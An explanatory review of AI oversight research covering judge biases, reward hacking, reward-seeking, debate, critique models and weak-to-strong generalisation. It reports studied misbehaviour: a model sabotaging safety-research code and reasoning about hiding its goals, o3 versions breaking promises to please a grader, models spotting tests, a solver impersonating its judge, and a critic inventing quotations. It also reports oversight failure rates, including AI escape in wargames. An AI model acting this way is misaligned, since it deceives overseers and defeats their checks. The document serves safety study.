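AI judges have some well-known preferences unrelated to quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed judges the same two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in only 24%. The researchers also padded answers by restating their contents. GPT-3.5 and the Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These are old models, and the gap between them suggests that stronger judges are much harder to fool with padding.

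Judges also tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The better a model recognised them, the more strongly it preferred them.

The judge's preferences about length and style are more dangerous in training than its preference about position, because the student controls how long its answers are and how they sound, and can learn to exploit this. Position bias gives it nothing to learn, since it doesn't control which answer appears first, and averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders removes most of that bias.

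Developers can subtract a penalty for length, but this corrects only one of the judge's biases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models held close to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length. When length is penalised, a student presumably learns to exploit another feature that the judge overrates.

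### Errors that the judge and student share

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowing for those models' accuracy.

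The standard remedy is an ensemble, a group of judges whose scores are combined cautiously, for example by using the lowest. Suppose three judges each overrate a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time. All three will overrate it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always err together, in which case the extra judges don't help.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models in a set-up like Gao and colleagues' and found that they nearly eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but student models still exploited errors that every member shared. The judges in an ensemble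 should therefore be as unlike one another as possible, which may become harder if the best models continue to grow more alike.

The extreme case of shared error is a model that judges itself with no criteria. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions, mostly about itself, and then choose its own reward from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions, but they produced very different behavior. Some models claimed to have feelings, some wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one inserted praise for its own answer. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model this small is a poor judge. Still, the runs show that self-assigned rewards can push the same model in very different directions when they aren't tied to any outside standard.

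### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on another model's output can transfer more than its visible content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that training had made broadly harmful, and they also removed numbers with sinister associations. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary models.

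The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The paper also proves that if both models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. Reading the data therefore can't rule out the problem, but using a teacher from another model family would probably prevent it.

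These experiments used text that the teacher wrote, not scores, so they apply most directly to methods that fine-tune a student on a judge's rewritten answers or written feedback, as Constitutional AI does in its first stage. A single score carries far less information than a page of text, but training uses many scores.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that learns to exploit its reward can also misbehave outside the task it was trained on. The team gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave worse in unrelated tests. When asked to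 work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them.

Ordinary RLHF afterwards made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Changing the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being the sort of system that defies its developers. The new instructions do not make the reward any more accurate.

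The exploitable reward in that study came from automatic tests, not an AI judge. Cheating an AI judge seems likely to generalise to other misbehaviour in the same way, but that is a guess.

### Siding with the grader

A model can also aim for a high score without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in an unintended way, from reward-seeking, where it works out what would score highly and acts on that. A reward-seeking model might decline to cheat on a programming task only because a grader would probably notice. It then behaves exactly as the developers intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that is simply doing the task.

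Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then does what its grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. Most of the tests used trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better in itself.

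The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
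|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale used for the coding-style comparisons, the difference grew from 0.7 to 4.2. The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing those about task completion, so those documents did not make it dishonest. It stopped breaking the promise when the documents said that the grader valued honesty. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between other authorities changed little. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points normally and by 86 after training to cheat.

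This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The trend varied between tasks, and the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell why.

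### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

When a model has learned the wrong behavior, developers usually train it on more varied tasks. This might backfire if the behavior is reward-seeking. Suppose a model has a separate useful habit for each kind of task, and a general habit of working out what the grader will reward, which starts out a thousand times rarer. Training consists of 10,000 updates, each of which multiplies the weight of any habit it rewards by e^0.001. With one kind of task, both habits grow by the same factor, so the general one stays rare. With ten kinds, each specific habit is rewarded in only 1,000 updates and grows 2.7-fold, while the general one is rewarded in all 10,000 and grows 22,000-fold. It ends up about eight times as common as any specific habit.

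This example assumes that the general habit is rewarded as often as the specific ones and that what it gains on one task carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a more careful toy model, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking win however rare it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) makes such arguments measurable with a framework that separates the training pressures acting on a trait. The argument from variety applies equally to honest general skills, such as reading instructions carefully, so variety doesn't favour reward-seeking over everything else.

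### Human audits on held-out cases

Refreshing the judge or using an ensemble still leaves AI systems checking one another. Yang and colleagues warn that students and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines. People can check for this by grading a random sample of the student's latest answers to prompts kept out of training, then comparing their grades with the judge's. The sample can be small, since if the judge badly overrates 2% of the answers, 150 careful audits have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^150).

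The auditors need enough time and expertise to recognise a bad answer, so the limits of human supervision still apply, though on a smaller scale. Developers also have to avoid repeatedly retraining the model until it passes, because the audit would then become another score to optimise. A reward-seeking model may also pass for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models recognised a conflict between a user and a grader as a test, and chose the user because they expected that answer to score well. An audit of such a model has to change what the model believes the grader rewards, as the invented documents did, and check whether the good behaviour continues.

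## Critiques and debate as help for a weaker judge

AI might help human auditors recognise bad answers. A model can point out possible flaws, or two models can debate, while a person still decides. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Most rely on the fact that a criticism, like an answer, is usually easier to check than to produce.

### Models that write critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. They also found 50% more of the flaws that writers had planted in misleading summaries. Most of the flaws they reported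 came straight from the model, so they found fewer on their own than people without help did.

Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticise. But the models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, and this gap did not clearly shrink with model size. A model may therefore detect a flawed answer without being able to show a person the flaw.

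OpenAI later built a stronger critic for code, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Critiques of ordinary programs are hard to grade because nobody knows what they have missed. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and then trained CriticGPT against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

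Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring mistakes. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They were typical of the people paid to rate ChatGPT's answers. There is no evidence that CriticGPT beat the best human reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform it.

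CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints far more often than people did. It did so less often than ordinary ChatGPT, but its rate was still "quite high". Critiques that list more problems catch more real bugs but also include more false ones. People who started from CriticGPT's critique did better on this trade-off than the model alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and much more thorough than those of people without help. Their false-alarm rate was lower than the model's but higher than that of people without help.

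The critic also helped outside programming. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. A second rater without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from using the critic to select which answers to review, which is useful in itself. The team did not test whether training on ratings made with the critic's help produces a better model. If the critic has consistent biases, people who rely on it may repeat them in their ratings.

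Training critics is the first step in recursive reward modelling, a plan that Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. As Saunders and colleagues describe it, developers train a model to give help that people can judge, then use that help to judge a harder task. Models trained on those judgments can then help people judge even harder tasks. For example, people could train a critic on short functions, use it to judge whole programs, and use the resulting models to judge the design of a large system. At each step, the help has to be easier to judge than the task it is used for, and errors at one step can affect all the later ones. McAleese and colleagues took only the first step, and do not know whether critiques can support further ones.

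### Debate as a training game

A critique may itself be wrong and need criticising in turn. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this exchange into a game between two models. Both see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so they can train by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

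*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. A person can look up the version and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the program.

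Irving and colleagues use a counting problem that shows how quickly a dispute can shrink. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She must give a count for each half of the range, and Bob disputes one of the counts. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
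|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to dispute. A dispute over the number of primes up to a million would take only 20 halvings.

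### What an ideal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to work out the limits of this approach. Let H be the judge's procedure for accepting or rejecting a claim about a question q. It must run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model proposes an answer x, the judge can decide questions of the form

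∃x H(q, x)

which asks whether there is any x that the judge would accept. If a second model can reply with y, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover a class of problems called PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Two ideal players can settle who should win by playing the game, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

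The judge may not need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation built from simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that gate against its two inputs. If there are s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate and three to check it.

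Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes in the small step that remains. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. They worry that people may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe.

Their own experiment replaced the human judge with a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, because the liar could then change its answer during the game.

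### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could win the prime-counting debate because he knew the right count for every range. If neither debater can find the error, Alice can win with a false claim, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a number n is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that n isn't prime, but Alice claims it is. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor n to know which, and no one knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. So he has to guess which claim to challenge, and the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor. Debaters in earlier experiments arrived at this kind of argument without being taught it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues see as a sign that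 training could produce it too.

In their solution, prover–estimator debate, Alice breaks her argument into claims and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true, so he does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong. Suppose one of 100 claims is false, neither debater can tell which, and Bob gives every claim 99%. If Alice picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. In the full method, the debate continues on the claim she picked, and human judgment settles the last round.

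The paper proves that Bob, using computation comparable to Alice's, can ensure that she gains almost nothing from his errors when she is dishonest. It also proves that an honest Alice wins if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ · ε, for a reasonably small number ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, because many studies would have to be mistaken to overturn it.

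Long deductions are harder because one bad step can ruin them. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is subdivided. A deduction with 1,024 steps, divided in half ten times, has ρ = 2 at each division, so the guarantee is only 1/2,048, which may be hard to learn from. The method also rejects true claims that have no stable argument, which is safer than accepting false ones but limits what debate can establish. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later fixed the error.

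### Do debates make judges more accurate?

Most of the encouraging experiments make the judge weaker by hiding information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the full story, argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote passages, and a program checked the quotes against the text. In consultancy, the comparison method, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

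| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89%, from an earlier study |

Debate helped both kinds of judge a great deal, but neither did better than judges who had read the story. The human figures are nearly equal, though Khan and colleagues expect people with the story to score above 89% on their questions, because they kept only those that careful readers had all answered correctly.

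The most promising result is that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. By contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. In these debates, persuasive skill helped the debater defending the correct answer more than the opponent, as Irving and colleagues had hoped.

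Some of this advantage comes from the debaters' access to the story. The results are weaker when the judge can see everything the debaters can. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate's effects as weak or absent on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

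Elasky and colleagues then looked for conditions under which debate does help. One model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. They scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic, rather than giving the judge only the solver's defence, raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models. In the other two, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither change was statistically significant.

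In the three combinations that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. Five combinations are too few for a general rule, but developers could easily test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

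Human judges may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy session, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while consultancy did not improve it. Groups using weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

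The results for model judges were mixed. With no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be chance. The people in this study were not experts in the topics, so their gains are weak evidence on whether debate can help a judge outperform an expert. None of these experiments shows an assisted judge doing better than experts working alone.

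### Oversight as the capability gap widens

A judge that copes with a slightly stronger model may fail against a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this in games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

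1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. This gap depends on the game as well as on the models' general ability, which the researchers measured with Chatbot Arena ratings. In debate, generally stronger models judged better but were no better at misleading a judge. In a game about malicious code, general ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer.

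The researchers also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives the estimated success of nested oversight when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

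| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Success rates fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger. These games only roughly resemble real oversight, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what users like. The debate figure also depends on the debaters really opposing each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Debate's large lead still suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal, but failure rates near 50% are much too high for a reliable safeguard.

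### Training a model through debate

Earlier studies of debate mostly tested finished models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model. A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training, judged each exchange eight times without seeing the correct answer. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

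When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice trained with Bob, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and Alice kept her gains.

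Her best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with ordinary AI feedback, and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The stability of this two-point gain matters more than its size, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and need a method that still works if they train for too long.

Alice also overtook the judge, which solved only about 67% of such problems itself. This happened both with and without debate, so a judge can train a student that outperforms it. But the judge was a small model, and people already knew the answers. Kenton and colleagues caution that debate may work less well on questions without a definite answer, where a judge may find it harder to distinguish sound reasoning from persuasive writing.

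Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every exchange. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although she used capital letters and made accusations of her own. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

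## Weak teachers and strong students

In the debate experiment, Alice became better at mathematics than the judge that scored her. People would need students like that to train AI systems more capable than themselves. This is hard to test directly because nobody would have the correct answers needed to score such a system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a substitute test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman AI, on tasks whose answers people already know.

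### How the experiment works

The researchers split a set of questions with known answers in half and fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on the first half. The teacher then gives a probability for each possible answer to the questions in the second half, and the researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. The student is not trained on the known answers. For comparison, the researchers also train a copy of the large model on the known answers, which gives a ceiling for the student's performance.

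The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones. If the student does worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

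Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, with two-way questions on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | An extra confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest teacher and largest student |
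| Chess puzzles, finding the best first move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT, predicting which answer people preferred | About 0.1, rarely above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the dialogues added about 0.1 to 0.2 |

The students nearly always beat their teachers, even though training only rewarded them for agreeing with the teacher. But the result was weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. In chess, students of very weak teachers sometimes played worse than the same model without this training.

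### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with the teacher, even if the student is right. The confidence loss reduces that penalty by also rewarding the student for being sure of its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, teacher's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1)

CE is cross-entropy, the same kind of penalty used to train reward models. Combining the two terms is equivalent to training on a mixed label. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which the second term counts as 1. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 · 0.3 + 0.75 · 1, or 0.825. Training then pushes the student from 90% towards 82.5%, whereas training on the teacher's label alone would push it towards 30%. α starts at zero and rises over the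 first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly from the teacher's labels at first.

Rewarding a model's confidence can also entrench its mistakes, as the self-grading experiments showed. Here the confidence loss works when the student knows much more than the teacher, but when the two were closer in size, it helped little or did slight harm. The method also used some outside information, because the researchers had balanced their datasets and so set the rounding threshold to count half of the answers in each batch as true. That made little difference in most cases but a large one in a few, and it is hard to see how to do the same for open-ended writing.

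### Why students can outdo their teachers

One explanation is that the student already represents the task internally, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple linear classifier to the large model's internal activations. Trained on correct labels, the classifier averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of the language tasks. When they fine-tuned the model on the teacher's partly wrong labels before fitting the classifier with correct ones, it averaged 78%, so the fine-tuning had made the right answers easier to extract from the activations. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%.

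The other explanation is that the teacher's errors are hard to imitate. As with human raters, random mistakes do little harm because they contain no pattern for the student to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial teachers that made the same number of mistakes but distributed them differently. Students far exceeded teachers whose errors were random, but barely improved on teachers that used a subset of the student's own internal features, because those errors were easy to reproduce.

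In the most extreme version, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

Students can also learn the task first and the teacher's mistakes later. In reward modelling with a large gap between teacher and student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. With unlimited data, ordinary training should produce a student that imitates the teacher perfectly, which means a PGR of zero.

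Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues doubt it will hold with human teachers, because a model pretrained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people would say, including when they are wrong.

### A theorem about disagreement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove a simple relation between a student's improvement and its disagreement with its teacher:

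error(student) ≤ error(teacher) − misfit

Error is the average squared difference from the correct answers. Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels.

Suppose the teacher's error is 25 and has two unrelated parts. The student's internal features can express the first part, which contributes 9, but not the second, which contributes 16. A student trained on the teacher's labels reproduces only the first part, so its own error is 9 and its misfit is 16.

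The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. The functions that the student can learn can be thought of as a flat surface, with the true function on the surface and the teacher's function above it. Training takes the student to the point on the surface closest to the teacher. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the true function meet at a right angle, so the squared distance between the teacher and the true function equals the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

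Researchers can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers, so if the theorem's conditions hold, they can use it to estimate how far the student has surpassed its teacher. The conditions are demanding because the student must be able to represent the correct function, and any average of two functions it can learn must also be one it can learn. This second condition holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result from numerical predictions to classification, with a similar restriction that they partly relax.

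The theorem also implies that a student flexible enough to reproduce every label exactly gains nothing, so a student's advantage over its teacher can't come from capacity alone. Other theories attribute the advantage to stronger regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, or to stopping training before the student has learned the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the number of examples the teacher labels can produce the effect without any of these factors.

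If the student filters out some errors and copies others, the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the best choice and weighting of teachers depends on which of their errors reach the student, so a less accurate teacher can be better if the student can't learn its mistakes. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can remove noise from its teacher's labels, but it is still limited by anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also finds that the teacher needs to be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy.

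### When the gains don't carry over

Burns and colleagues mostly tested students on questions like the ones in training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

Some students fell below their teachers even on familiar data. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did 3.1 points worse than its teacher on that dataset, although a Llama student gained 1.7 points. Another student, trained with the confidence loss on harmlessness data, had a PGR above 15 because the ceiling was less than 0.1 points above the teacher, so a gain of just over one point was enough. PGR is a poor measure when the gap is that small. On a different harmlessness dataset, the same student did 0.4 points worse than its teacher.

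Le and colleagues improved transfer by penalising the student for moving too far from its original internal representations. They also found that students trained in the ordinary way averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets. The teacher's weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points, so most of the shortfall would have remained with correct labels.

Good average performance can also hide serious mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes students that become confidently wrong in the teacher's blind spots, where the teacher's labels cannot correct them. Variation in the student's confidence may give early warning of these mistakes.

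In reinforcement learning, the student's reasoning before training also seems to matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that models learned from scarce, noisy or self-generated rewards if their written steps supported their answers. The other models quickly reached high training scores by memorising. Fine-tuning them on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning made them generalise.

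### Where the comparison with humans fails

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiment and the problem of people supervising superhuman models. First, imitating people will probably be easier for superhuman models than imitating small models was for the large models in the experiment. Second, the large models were trained on human writing about many of the test tasks, and may have seen similar questions. Superhuman knowledge might come from other kinds of training, without human examples that make it easy to draw out. Both differences would make the published results too optimistic. They add that future models may learn in ways that nobody can yet predict.

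They tested the second difference with image recognition. The student was a vision model pretrained without labels, so it had never seen an example of the task. Its teacher, the 2012 network AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so the PGR was about 0.42. Knowledge that a model acquired without human labels can therefore still be recovered, at least in a simple classification task.

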